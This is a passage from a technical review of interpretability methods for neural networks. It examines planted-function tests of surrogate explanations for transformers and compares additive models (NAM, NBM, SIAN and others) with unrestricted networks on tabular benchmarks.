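| "worst perfect" | 0 | 0.0 |

An additive surrogate, even one whose weights depend on position, must give "perfect" a weight of zero in the second position, because adding the second copy did not change the score. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", but BERT's score is 0.0. The contradiction comes from comparing texts of different lengths. Weights of 1.25 for "perfect" and −1.25 for "worst" in either position match all three scores for the two-word texts.

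Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP values for the repeated texts, where the correct value is 1.5 per word. The values were about right for a ReLU network, but for BERT and GPT-2 they were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. A constant output produces this pattern. If the output is always 2.5 and the empty text scores 0, the copies share 2.5 equally, so each gets 2.5 in a one-word text and 0.25 in a ten-word text. SHAP divided the network's output correctly, but the output itself was wrong, so the values would have misled a scientist who used them to learn about the data.

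### Are repeated words a fair test?

Texts like these almost never occur in the training data. Only about four of 25,000 training texts would have five words or fewer. In a 15-word text, the chance of four or more copies of "perfect" is about one in 200, and the chance of 15 copies is about 3 in 10²⁰.

The labels also provide little information about extreme log odds. If the planted value is 6 and the network outputs 4, both probabilities are above 0.98, and the error adds about 0.01 to the expected training loss. Underestimating a planted value of 1.5 by the same two points adds about 0.41, nearly 40 times as much. Training therefore does little to make a network keep raising its output as the number of favourable words increases.

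A network could do very well on ordinary texts and still fail this test. Suppose it multiplies the average weight of the words by 15. Its output is then the same however many times "perfect" is repeated. But it is correct on any text of exactly 15 words, and most texts are close to that length. The planted log odds have a variance of about 5.6, and this network's mean squared error is about 0.2, so it reproduces the planted rule with an R² of about 0.96.

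The ReLU networks learned from the same kind of data and did follow the line, which supports the test. But a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so it tends to continue in a straight line beyond its training data, and here a straight line was the right answer. A planted rule that levelled off would have favoured the transformers. The experiment is good evidence that the transformers had not learned a sum that holds for any text, but weak evidence about how well a sum describes them on texts like those in training.

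### Fitting surrogates to the trained transformers

A second experiment is more useful for that question. Leemann and colleagues drew 10,000 new texts from the same distribution, ran them through the trained transformers and fitted three surrogates to the outputs. The linear surrogate had one weight per word. The additive surrogate had a separate weight for each word at each of the 30 positions, for 300 weights in all. SLALOM had two numbers per word, a value and an importance. The table gives the mean squared errors for the shallowest and deepest models.

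| Model | Layers | Linear | Additive | SLALOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| DistilBERT | 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | 12 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| BERT | 1 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| BERT | 12 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.19 |

SLALOM had the lowest error in all twelve combinations of model and depth tested. For one-layer BERT, its error was 72 per cent lower than the linear surrogate's. Its advantage was much smaller for GPT-2, and with two layers of GPT-2 the margins of error overlapped.

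The additive column can't be a fair measure of additive models. A linear surrogate is an additive model that gives each word the same weight at every position, so the best additive fit should be at least as good as the linear fit, apart from slight overfitting. But the reported additive fit was worse every time. The likely cause is the fitting procedure. Leemann and colleagues used the LASSO, a form of least squares with a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero, because plain least squares was numerically unstable.

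A rough calculation supports this. Under the usual definition, the penalty of 0.01 shrinks a weight by 0.01 divided by the variance of its input. For a word that appears at a given position in one text in 20, the shrinkage is about 0.2. Across the six words with non-zero weights and the first 15 positions, this adds about 0.2 to the mean squared error, which is within the range of gaps between the additive and linear surrogates (0.07 to 0.30).

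The linear surrogate's errors are also small compared with how much the log odds vary. If the transformers' outputs varied as much as the planted log odds, errors of 0.20 to 0.51 would mean an R² between 0.91 and 0.96. If they varied half as much, R² would be between 0.82 and 0.93. For ordinary texts from this dataset, a sum described the transformers fairly well, though a softmax-weighted average described them better. Leemann and colleagues conclude that linear and additive models fail to capture what the transformers learned, illustrating this with repetitions of "perfect", but that conclusion seems too strong for these ordinary texts.

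### Data generated by SLALOM

Leemann and colleagues then generated data from a known SLALOM and checked whether they could recover it. They took 200 words from film reviews, based each word's value on how often it appeared in positive and negative reviews, and made the importances correlate with the values. They drew text lengths uniformly from 1 to 30. They then trained transformers on 400,000 texts and fitted a SLALOM to their outputs.

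For a two-layer DistilBERT, the fitted surrogate matched the planted log odds, and its values and importances corresponded well to the planted ones. Across all models and depths, the mean squared error was below 0.0002 for the log odds and below 0.02 for the parameters. The log-odds error is surprisingly low. With a 200-word vocabulary, random noise in 400,000 yes-or-no labels should leave an error of about 0.004, so these runs presumably used a smaller vocabulary, which the published procedure allows.

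The result shows that transformers can learn this kind of function and that the fitting procedure can find it. It doesn't clearly show that SLALOMs are easier to learn than sums, because the datasets differ in other ways. The SLALOM models trained on 16 times as many texts, and about one in 30 of those texts had a single word, which directly reveals that word's value. Single-word texts almost never occur in the linear dataset. A fairer comparison would use the same text lengths and amount of data for both rules.

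### Dependent inputs and an irrelevant one

Words in these datasets are independent of one another. Ferrere and colleagues planted a function of dependent inputs instead. Their three inputs lie between −1 and 1 and have the joint density

p(x) = (1/8) × [1 + ρ(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)]

with ρ between −1/3 and 1. The function is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂), with formulas for the three terms that satisfy Hooker's definition of the functional ANOVA. The third input is correlated with the other two but has no effect.

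They trained a neural network and a set of boosted trees on this function, then compared estimates of the main effects from their own method, versions of SHAP, an ANOVA method for trees and two kinds of model built from separate curves. All the estimates closely followed the true curves for x₁ and x₂ and gave x₃ an effect close to zero.

That is reassuring, since Hoeffding's formula can give an irrelevant input a main effect when inputs are dependent.

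But the example is an easy test. The correlation between any two inputs is ρ/3, which is always below one third, and many pairs of real features are much more closely related. The third input also can't serve as a proxy for the product of the other two, because the average of x₁x₂ is ρ/9 whatever the value of x₃. In the earlier example, an additive surrogate reached an R² of 0.81 by using an irrelevant input that nearly always equalled the product. A test with such an input would show which methods confuse a main effect with an interaction.

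Ferrere and colleagues also made the comparison by eye, on plots of the main effects, so it doesn't measure how accurately the methods estimate the interaction f₁₂.

### ORACLE and pairwise interactions

Interactions are the main target of ORACLE, a method that Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, apply to networks whose training is finished. The method runs in four steps:

1. Divide the range of each input into a few bins.
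2. Fit the network's outputs by least squares with a constant, one value per bin for each input, and a table of values for each pair of inputs.
3. Adjust each pair table so that its rows and columns average to zero.
4. Take the root mean square of each table as the strength of that pair's interaction.

Step 3 resembles the purification described earlier, except that purification moves the row and column averages into the main effects, while the published ORACLE algorithm discards them and keeps only the table's overall average. Discarding the row and column averages changes the surrogate's predictions unless the least-squares fit has already made them zero.

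Kim and colleagues compared ORACLE with five methods that estimate Shapley interactions, which extend the Shapley value to give each pair of inputs a score. Their planted function is a classical factorial design with five inputs, each 1 or −1. Its output is a constant plus five main effects and ten products of pairs, a few of them with large coefficients. The 32 possible combinations of input values are equally likely.

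The main score, NDCG@5, adds up the true strengths of each method's five top-ranked pairs, with less weight for lower places, and divides by the total for the correct ranking. Kim and colleagues also ran the comparison on four datasets without a planted function. For those, the correct ranking comes from averages of the trained network's outputs, so the score measures how well a method describes the network, whether or not the network is right about the data.

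| Data | ORACLE | Five Shapley methods |
|---|---|---|
| Planted factorial design | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Airfoil noise, 5 inputs | 0.91 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| kin8nm, 8 inputs | 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.94 |
| Image features from CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.82 to 0.93 |
| Text features from AG News | 0.81 | 0.86 to 0.96 |

Kim and colleagues prove that with two bins per input, ORACLE's surrogate has the same form as the planted function, so its perfect score on that function mostly confirms that the software works. Two of the Shapley methods also scored above 0.998.

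Two other scores on the planted function are odd. One measures whether the estimated strengths have the right size as well as the right order, with 1 for a perfect match. ORACLE should recover the coefficients exactly, but it got 0.64, and the others got less than 0.07. A mistake in the paper's appendix may partly explain this. Its formula for the correct answer adds the network's average output to every pair table. If the code does the same, the reference strengths are wrong unless that average is zero.

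The other score measures whether a method finds the cells where an interaction is strongest, and ORACLE got zero. The product of two inputs that are each 1 or −1 has the same absolute value in all four cells, so there is no strongest cell to find. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' explanation for the zero, which is that the true interactions are concentrated on a few points.

### Where ORACLE falls short

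On the airfoil data, ORACLE's confidence interval for NDCG@5 (0.69 to 1.00) overlaps that of the best Shapley method (0.59 to 1.00), although Kim and colleagues state that ORACLE's intervals are consistently above those of the other methods. Even a poor ranking can also get a high NDCG@5 when there are only ten pairs. If the true strengths resemble ORACLE's own estimates for this network, a random ranking would score about 0.74 on average. By that standard, the Shapley methods did little better than chance on this dataset, and ORACLE did clearly better.

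A simpler method, which averages the network's outputs separately for each pair of inputs, did better still, scoring 0.99. This isn't surprising, because the correct ranking is defined by such averages. The definition uses Hoeffding's formula, so when inputs are dependent, the ranking can count part of a main effect as an interaction, and a method that makes the same mistake gets a higher score.

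The number of bins also affects the results. On the airfoil data, NDCG@5 was 0.98 with five bins per input and 0.85 with nine. With five inputs, nine bins require 681 coefficients and five bins only 181, so using nine bins leaves less data to estimate each coefficient.

A good ranking of pairs also doesn't imply a faithful surrogate. Kim and colleagues break down the variation in one airfoil network's outputs and report that 26 per cent is left over after main effects and pairs. They get that percentage by dividing the remainder by the sum of all the listed terms, which is larger than the actual total. The remainder is 20,296 and the actual total is 46,611, so the surrogate misses 44 per cent of the variation and its reconstruction R² is about 0.56.

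The main effects and pairwise effects alone add up to 56,847, more than the total variation they are supposed to divide. This can happen when inputs are dependent. The missing 44 per cent isn't necessarily due to interactions among three or more inputs, because ORACLE's surrogate is constant within each bin and would leave a remainder even for a smooth additive function.

ORACLE did worse than all five Shapley methods on the image and text data. The network under study there was a small one trained on eight numbers that summarised the internal features of ResNet-18, for images, or BERT, for text. Kim and colleagues suggest that each number mixes many properties of the image or text, so the output can change a lot within a single bin. They recommend ORACLE for inputs that each have a clear meaning, such as the settings of an engineering experiment.

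### Comparing the designs

The three experiments check different steps between the planted function and the explanation. Leemann and colleagues trained networks on noisy labels, so either the network or the surrogate could fail, and their results include both kinds of failure. Ferrere and colleagues compared the final curves with the true ones, which would reveal a large error but not where it arose. Kim and colleagues used the network itself as the standard on most of their datasets. This excludes the network's errors, but the result then depends on how they define an interaction.

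Of the planted functions, only the SLALOM contains interactions among three or more inputs, and Leemann and colleagues recovered it with a surrogate of the same form. ORACLE can't represent such interactions, and Kim and colleagues planted only pairs, so their experiment didn't test how a larger interaction affects the pair tables. A three-way product would go entirely into the remainder if the inputs were balanced and independent, but if they were dependent, some of it could appear as pairwise interactions that the function doesn't contain. Adding such a product to the factorial design would easily test this.

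The experimenter also chooses how much interaction a planted function contains. Recovering ten planted pairs shows that a method can find pairs, but it doesn't show how much of a network's behaviour on real data consists of pairs. For example, the method that ranked every planted pair correctly left nearly half of the airfoil network's variation unexplained.

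## Networks trained to be additive, with and without interactions

Real datasets don't come with a known function, but researchers can still measure how much accuracy a model loses by leaving out interactions. They train an additive model and an unrestricted model on the same data and compare their errors on new cases. With unlimited data, perfect training and squared error as the score, the gap would be

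(error of the best additive model) − (error of the best unrestricted model) = E[(F(x) − g(x))²]

Here F(x) is the average outcome for cases with inputs x, and g is the additive function closest to F. Random noise in the outcomes adds the same amount to both errors, so it cancels out of the gap between them, and the gap measures how much interaction the task requires. With limited data, the unrestricted model is more likely to overfit, or fit chance patterns in the training sample, so an additive model can have lower error even if F contains interactions.

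Equally accurate networks can compute different functions, so none of this shows whether an additive model describes an already trained network. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) trained small networks to predict California house prices, some with a penalty on interactions. A light penalty cut a measure of the network's interactions from 0.855 to 0.073 and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378.

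An additive model can still reveal a problem that other models may share. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted one to the records of pneumonia patients and found that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. This pattern came from how hospitals triaged these patients, not from any benefit of asthma. Di Cecco points out that an unrestricted network could use the same pattern without anyone noticing, but finding out whether a particular network does requires testing it.

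### One small network per feature

Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (*Neural Additive Models*, 2020) replaced each curve of a GAM with a small neural network that receives a single feature. The Neural Additive Model, or NAM, sums the outputs of these subnetworks and a constant, then applies the usual link function. After training, they shifted each curve to average zero over the training data and added the average they had removed to the constant.

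Training the subnetworks together matters when features are correlated. Suppose house prices depend only on residents' income, but older residents tend to earn more. A subnetwork trained alone on age would learn an age effect, and adding it to the income effect would count the same influence twice. In joint training, all the subnetworks share one prediction error, so once the income curve is right, an age effect would not reduce it further. When Di Cecco trained one network per feature separately and then combined them with fitted weights, the mean squared error on house prices was 0.499, compared with 0.388 for a NAM.

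Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary subnetworks tended to learn curves that were too smooth. A sudden jump in a curve requires a hidden unit with a very large weight, which training has trouble reaching. They therefore designed the ExU unit (short for "exp-centered"), which computes

h(x) = f(e^w × (x − b))

where w and b are learned and f is a ReLU with a cap, for example at 1. The slope e^w grows exponentially with w, so small changes in w can make the unit much steeper. They start w at around 3 or 4, which gives slopes of roughly 20 to 55. With a slope of 55, the output climbs from 0 to 1 while x moves by only 0.018, and it is constant everywhere else. One unit can therefore add a jump without disturbing the rest of the curve.

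To test ExU units, Agarwal and colleagues gave each of 100 evenly spaced points an unrelated random probability. Ordinary ReLU networks learned a fairly smooth curve, while ExU networks fit the jumps between points much better. This flexibility also lets ExU networks fit noise, so they need strong regularisation. The researchers randomly switched off hidden units and whole features during training, penalised large weights and large outputs, and averaged several trained models.

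On MIMIC-II, a dataset of intensive-care patients, additive models with ExU units learned much jumpier curves than those with standard units, yet both kinds had an AUC of about 0.829. (AUC measures how well a classifier ranks patients who died above those who survived, and 1 is perfect.) These results don't support the claim in "Neural Additive Models" that accurate additive models require jagged curves. They also show that even two additive models can be equally accurate and give a doctor different pictures of how the risk of death changes with a blood test.

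The table gives their main results from 2020, which are now of historical interest. A lower RMSE (root mean squared error) is better, as is a higher AUC. The boosted additive model is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which builds each curve from a very large number of shallow decision trees, taking the features one at a time. The boosted trees in the next row can use interactions.

| Model | House prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) |
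|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic | 0.728 | 4.344 | 0.791 | 0.975 |
| NAM | 0.562 | 3.490 | 0.830 | 0.980 |
| Boosted additive (EBM) | 0.557 | 3.512 | 0.835 | 0.976 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.532 | 3.345 | 0.844 | 0.981 |
| Unrestricted network | 0.492 | 3.324 | 0.832 | 0.978 |

On house prices, the NAM closed about three quarters of the gap in squared error between the linear model and the unrestricted network. The prices have a variance of about 1.33, of which the NAM explained 76 per cent and the network 82 per cent. For intensive-care deaths and card fraud, the NAM and the network differed by only 0.002, no more than the usual variation between test folds. Curved effects therefore improved predictions much more than interactions did on these four tasks, at least for the interactions that this network could learn.

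### From eight features to thousands

A typical NAM needs about 6,400 parameters per feature, which soon becomes impractical for text. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* reduces the cost by building every curve from one shared set of basis functions:

f_i(x_i) = a_i1 × h₁(x_i) + a_i2 × h₂(x_i) + … + a_iB × h_B(x_i)

A single network computes the functions h₁ to h_B, usually about 100 of them, for all features, and only the weights a_i1 to a_iB are specific to feature i. The resulting Neural Basis Model (NBM) is still a GAM, and a reader can plot its curves in the same way. It has about 63,000 parameters in the shared network and 101 more per feature, so it is about as large as a NAM at ten features and much smaller beyond that.

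The difference is largest on Newsgroups, a collection of articles with 146,016 word features. The NAM had 984 million parameters and processed 23 articles a second, while the NBM had 18 million and processed about 9,000. Much of the NBM's speed comes from computing the basis functions for an absent word once and reusing them, since nearly all the words are absent from any one article.

Pairwise terms can share basis functions too. For a set of bird photographs described by 278 features, sharing them reduced a pairwise model from 320 million parameters to 66 million. The Newsgroups features form more than ten billion pairs, which is too many to model even with shared functions.

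Results on text and images also depend on what counts as a feature. The 278 bird features are attributes such as "orange legs" and "striped wings", which another network, ResNet-50, helps to compute from the photograph. That network combines thousands of pixels in a nonlinear way, so a model that is additive in the attributes isn't additive in the image. If it identifies birds accurately, that shows only that the attributes interact little. Similarly, the Newsgroups features are word frequencies that ignore word order, so no model trained on them could distinguish "not good, bad" from "not bad, good". Comparisons of accuracy by interaction order are easier to interpret on tabular data, where the features come with the dataset.

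### Choosing which interactions to add

A GA2M extends a GAM with pairwise terms, but including every pair takes a lot of computation and gives the reader too many plots. Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues introduced the GA2M in 2013. Their method first fits the main effects, then scores each pair by how much a crude four-cell table would reduce the remaining error, and adds only the pairs with the best scores.

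This approach becomes harder at higher orders. Thirty features form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 142,506 sets of five. To find the few sets that matter, Enouen and Liu, in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022), start from a trained network. Their method, SIAN, has five steps:

1. Train an unrestricted network on the data.
2. Measure how strongly each single feature affects its output, and keep those above a threshold.
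3. List the sets with one more feature. Discard a set unless more than half of the subsets that leave out one of its features are already on the list of those kept.
4. Measure the strength of the remaining sets, keep those above the threshold, and repeat step 3 up to the chosen order.
5. Train a new model with one small subnetwork for each set kept, and add the subnetworks' outputs.

Statisticians call the rule in step 3 heredity. Under it, a pair needs both of its features on the list, a triple needs at least two of its three pairs, and a set of four needs three of its four triples. The rule is reasonable because three features can interact only if all three of their pairs do, as the first section explained. But if several pairs fall just below the threshold, the rule excludes a triple that might have passed.

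In theory, an interaction's strength is the average squared mixed derivative of the network's output. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its mixed derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even when its features interact strongly. Enouen and Liu therefore adapt Archipelago, a detection method that compares the network's outputs as groups of inputs change. The search can still only find interactions that the unrestricted network has learned.

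SPAM, a polynomial model that Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan published in 2022, includes all the pairs but ties their coefficients together. Its second-order part is a sum of a few squares:

λ₁ × (u₁₁x₁ + … + u₁_d x_d)² + λ₂ × (u₂₁x₁ + … + u₂_d x_d)² + …

Multiplying out the squares gives a coefficient for every product x_i x_j. With 278 features and ten squares, 2,790 numbers determine all 38,503 pair coefficients. But each pair can contribute only a multiple of x_i x_j, and a reader may have to read through thousands of small coefficients with no short list of important pairs.

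Purification, which the section on the functional ANOVA described, removes main effects from pairwise terms after training. The tensor-product networks of Park, Kong and colleagues keep them out from the start. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, explain that these networks build each interaction from products of one-input functions that average to zero. A pair term then has the form

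φ₁(x₁)ψ₁(x₂) + φ₂(x₁)ψ₂(x₂) + …

The pair term averages to zero over either input, so it can't contain a main effect. In principle this doesn't reduce accuracy, because any main effect removed from the pair term can be added to the separate curves. But the averages treat the inputs as independent, which has drawbacks when they are correlated.

### Accuracy by order

The table combines two sets of results on tabular data. The 2022 results come from Enouen and Liu, who used SIAN for orders one, two, three and five. The 2026 results come from *Neural Additive Experts* by Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, who compared a NAM, a NAM with all pairwise terms and an ordinary network. MSE is mean squared error. The two rows for song year use different units.

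| Dataset | Year | Score | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy | 2022 | MSE | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike rentals | 2022 | MSE | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 2022 | MSE | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 2022 | MSE | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
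| Song year | 2022 | MSE | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Higgs boson | 2022 | AUC | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |
| MIMIC-III deaths | 2022 | AUC | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| California house prices | 2026 | MSE | 0.327 | 0.242 | – | – | 0.251 |
| MIMIC-II deaths | 2026 | AUC | 0.834 | 0.843 | – | – | 0.835 |
| MIMIC-III deaths | 2026 | AUC | 0.813 | 0.825 | – | – | 0.815 |
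| High income | 2026 | AUC | 0.910 | 0.912 | – | – | 0.914 |
| Card fraud | 2026 | AUC | 0.977 | 0.985 | – | – | 0.981 |
| Song year | 2026 | MSE | 85.25 | 79.80 | – | – | 78.48 |

On most of these tasks, adding pairwise interactions improved the model more than adding interactions of any higher order. For bike rentals, pairwise interactions removed two thirds of the error. An obvious candidate for the source of this gain is the interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day, because commuters and weekend riders use the bikes at different times. For appliance energy, the model without interactions was the best in the table, and performance got worse as Enouen and Liu added interactions. In the 2026 comparison, the pairwise model scored better than the unrestricted network on four of the six datasets, though some margins were small.

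Comparing interaction orders within one method also hides how much the choice of method affects error. On house prices, SIAN with pairs had an error of 0.302 in 2022. On the same data, a boosted GA2M had 0.265, and NODE-GA2M, which builds its terms from trees trained like a neural network, had 0.222. Although it models only pairs, NODE-GA2M had a lower error than both SIAN at order five and the unrestricted network. SIAN's improvement from order two to order five is therefore weak evidence that house prices involve interactions among three or more features.

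The unrestricted network still outperformed SIAN on song year and Higgs boson, which have by far the most training examples. Higher-order interactions may explain this, but so may capacity, since SIAN's subnetworks had hidden layers of only 16, 12 and 8 units, compared with 256, 128 and 64 in the unrestricted network. NODE-GA2M closed about half of the gap on both datasets using no interactions beyond pairs.

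Such comparisons reveal little about a particular network, as the bike rental data illustrate. The pairwise model's low error shows that the data contain a strong interaction, which a network with hundreds of hidden units could easily represent. Yet the unrestricted network did hardly better than the model with no interactions, so it probably had not learned this interaction well.

### Additivity as a dial

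Interaction order is a whole number, so a GAM is either strictly additive or includes specific interactions. Two methods from 2026 instead use a penalty to vary the amount of interaction gradually.

Xiong and colleagues give each feature several small networks, which they call experts, and mix the experts' outputs with weights that depend on all the features. The contribution of feature i is

o_i = r_i1(x) × g_i1(x_i) + … + r_iK(x) × g_iK(x_i)

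where the weights r are positive and sum to 1. The prediction is the sum of these contributions and a constant. A longitude near the middle of California might have one expert for the coast and another for the inland desert, with latitude deciding how to mix them. The penalty λ makes a feature's experts agree. Once they are identical the mixing has no effect, and the model is a GAM.

They measure additivity by how much of the variance of a feature's contribution the feature itself can predict, averaged over the features. A GAM scores 1. On California house prices they found:

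| Penalty λ | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The headline RMSE of 0.451 is close to the 0.443 of boosted trees and better than the 0.476 of the best GA2M in the comparison. The model that achieved it has an additivity of 0.562, and over 40 per cent of the variance of a typical feature's contribution depends on other features. When the penalty was strong enough to make the model additive, it did slightly worse than a NAM, which had an RMSE of 0.572.

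Xiong and colleagues still list the model among those that need only one plot per feature. Each plot shows the highest and lowest outputs of the feature's experts, and the feature's contribution always lies between them. But at λ = 0.1 the actual contributions spanned about 95 per cent of that range, so the plot often leaves the contribution to a given prediction very uncertain. To reproduce a prediction, the reader would need the mixing weights, which depend on all eight features at once. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, as SHAP values do, but that doesn't make the network additive.

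The method's advantage is clearest on simulated data. In one test the outcome was x₂ × sin(4πx₁) + x₂ plus a little noise, where x₂ is 1 or −1. The sine wave turns upside down when x₂ changes sign, so its average is flat and an additive model can't use it. The NAM had an RMSE of 0.711, almost exactly the theoretical minimum for an additive model when the two inputs are independent. The model with experts had an RMSE of 0.107. When Xiong and colleagues made x₁ a strong predictor of x₂, the NAM's error fell to 0.609, because a curve for x₁ could reproduce part of the interaction.

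Di Cecco applies the penalty to an ordinary network instead. Take two cases from the data, x and x̃, and exchange their values of feature i. The penalty uses

Q_i = f(x) − f(x with x̃'s value of i) − f(x̃ with x's value of i) + f(x̃)

This is the four-point test, with feature i as one input and all the remaining features as the other. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the average of Q_i², which Di Cecco calls the quadrilateral loss. He proves that, if all combinations of feature values are possible, f is additive exactly when Q_i is zero for every feature and every pair of cases. Like Archipelago, the test uses output differences, so it works on ReLU networks.

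On house prices, setting λ = 0.1 removed 91 per cent of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 0.008. Setting λ = 300 removed almost all of it, but the error rose from 0.370 to 0.470. Di Cecco concludes that most of the interactions a network learns are redundant.

There may be a simpler explanation. If features are independent, the average of Q_i² is four times the variance of all the interactions that involve feature i. With eight features and only pairwise interactions, the mean of these averages over the features equals the total variance of the interactions. The unpenalised network's value of 0.855 would then mean that the variance of its interactions is about two thirds of the variance of the house prices, although interactions reduced its squared error by only about 0.1.

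The excess probably comes from impossible combinations of features, such as districts in the ocean, where training doesn't determine the network's output. The penalty can also apply where there are no data, because two of its four terms use the exchanged cases, which often aren't realistic. Di Cecco says otherwise because the penalty starts from two real cases. A light penalty may mostly have corrected the network's outputs for impossible districts, which would barely reduce accuracy.

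This also makes the percentages hard to interpret. With λ = 1, a larger network kept 1.6 per cent of the interaction measured in its unpenalised version, and its error was 0.328, slightly below the 0.338 of the best strictly additive model in the study. The unpenalised measure was about 1.6, so about 0.025 remained. That isn't negligible when the errors of the best additive model and the unrestricted network (0.282) differ by only 0.056.

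The case for the penalty is stronger on small datasets. On a dataset of 1,599 wines, penalties between 0.3 and 3 lowered the test error in all ten runs, so at least some of the interactions the network had learned were overfitting. On three of six datasets, the best strictly additive model had a lower error than the unrestricted network. The largest gain was in predicting the strength of concrete, where boosted one-split trees halved the error. Two of the three additive neural models also beat the unrestricted network there, with errors of 48.0 and 51.9 against 64.2, but the NAM did worse, at 80.1. The gain therefore seems to come partly from additivity and partly from the trees.

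Di Cecco also tested three small medical datasets and states that every additive method beat the unrestricted network on all of them. But in his results for diabetes progression, the boosted one-split trees had a higher error (0.332) than the network (0.320).

SIAN selects interactions by their strength in an unrestricted network, but one of his findings suggests that this strength may be a poor guide to which interactions a constrained model needs. Across 20 runs on four datasets, he compared how strongly each feature interacted before the penalty took effect with how much of that interaction survived. The average rank correlation was only 0.25, and in some runs it was negative. This evidence is indirect, since he ranked features rather than pairs and didn't train a SIAN.

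A penalised network is also harder to read than a GAM, because it has no separate curve for each feature. The analyst plots the output against one feature while holding the others at their averages, and the plot is valid at other values of those features only if the remaining interactions are small. The analyst must decide how much interaction is acceptable. When Di Cecco used an automatic search to tune λ for accuracy on house prices, the result was about 0.06, which kept much of the interaction that the penalty was meant to remove.

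### Multiplying curves instead of adding them

Liu and Hiabu argue that sums are a poor way to describe strong interactions, because averaging can cancel an effect completely. Their example is

y = x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃) + noise

with independent inputs and an x₃ that averages −1. The factor 1 + x₃ then averages zero, so the average of y is zero for every value of x₁. The main effect of x₁ is a flat line, although doubling x₁ quadruples the noise-free output.

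With the chosen distributions (standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 0.8, and means of 0, −1 and −1), the main effects account for about 10 per cent of the variance of the noise-free function, the pairs for 44 per cent and the three-way term for 46 per cent. A GAM could therefore reach an R² of at most 0.10, and a GA2M with every pair 0.54, even though multiplying three curves together describes the function exactly.

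Their method, Tensor Separation Learning, predicts with a sum of stages, each of which is the difference of two products:

λ₊ × m₊₁(x₁) × … × m₊ₚ(xₚ) − λ₋ × m₋₁(x₁) × … × m₋ₚ(xₚ)

Every m is a curve for one feature and is always positive, so a rising curve always makes its product larger. If curves could be negative, their signs would be hard to interpret, because two negative factors make a positive product. The algorithm fits each new stage to the error that the earlier stages left, then readjusts all the constants λ together.

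Liu and Hiabu compared the method with other models on 27 regression datasets. With either two or ten stages allowed, it was among the three best interpretable models on 17 datasets and the best on five. An older method that also sums products was the best on 13, and a boosted GA2M was the best on five. Liu and Hiabu split the data into training and test sets only once, so close results could change with another split.

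The older method and the new one both did especially well on data about social mobility. With up to ten stages, the new method had an RMSE of 9.48, compared with 17.65 to 21.71 for the boosted trees, random forest and GA2M. However, Liu and Hiabu note that this dataset is known to be additive on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of a product of positive curves is a sum of curves, so a GAM with a logarithmic link might also have done well. Part of the advantage may come from fitting the sums on the wrong scale.

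The method is also harder to read than its formula suggests. Each stage has two curves per feature, so a model of house prices with eight features has 32 curves at two stages and 160 at ten. Its RMSE was about $54,600 with up to two stages and about $49,400 with up to ten, slightly worse than the GA2M's $48,900. A reader also has to multiply eight factors for each product, and one factor close to zero can bring the whole product close to zero.

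The curves also aren't unique. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ always have the same sign. If you double the curve for x₁ on its negative values and halve the curve for x₂ on its negative values, the product stays the same for every case in the data. Liu and Hiabu call this kind of ambiguity the method's main limitation. They average curves from different random samples of the training data, but the samples can produce different curves, so they first have to discard those that don't match.

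### Curves that change when features are correlated

Strictly additive models have a similar problem, which statisticians call concurvity. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ differ by x₁ − x₂, which has a variance of only 0.1, while the output of x₁ + x₂ has a variance of 3.9. Each model is therefore an excellent surrogate for the other, with an R² of about 0.97. But the plot for x₂ is a line with a slope of 1 in the first model and a flat line in the second.

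In the California data, the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8. Di Cecco compared the curves from four additive methods, including a NAM and boosted one-split trees, and found that they agreed closely wherever there were many districts. He takes this as evidence that the data determine a single best additive function, but concedes that for strongly correlated features the agreement may come from the methods' shared preference for smooth curves.

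His methods agreed less well on accuracy. Additive networks trained in three different ways had errors between 0.38 and 0.40, which he calls the additive limit of the dataset. But his boosted one-split trees, which are also additive, reached 0.338, and the NAM of Agarwal and colleagues had an RMSE equivalent to 0.316, though on different test data. At least some of his networks' curves must therefore have missed real detail.

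Training the same method repeatedly can also give different curves. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* reports that the curves of NAMs often diverged between runs that differed only in their random starting weights, especially where data were scarce. NBMs were considerably more stable. That makes their plots easier to rely on, but their curves may also agree because they are built from the same functions, which limits the shapes they can take. Agarwal and colleagues plot the curves from all the models in an ensemble on top of one another, along with the density of the data, so a reader can see where the curves disagree.

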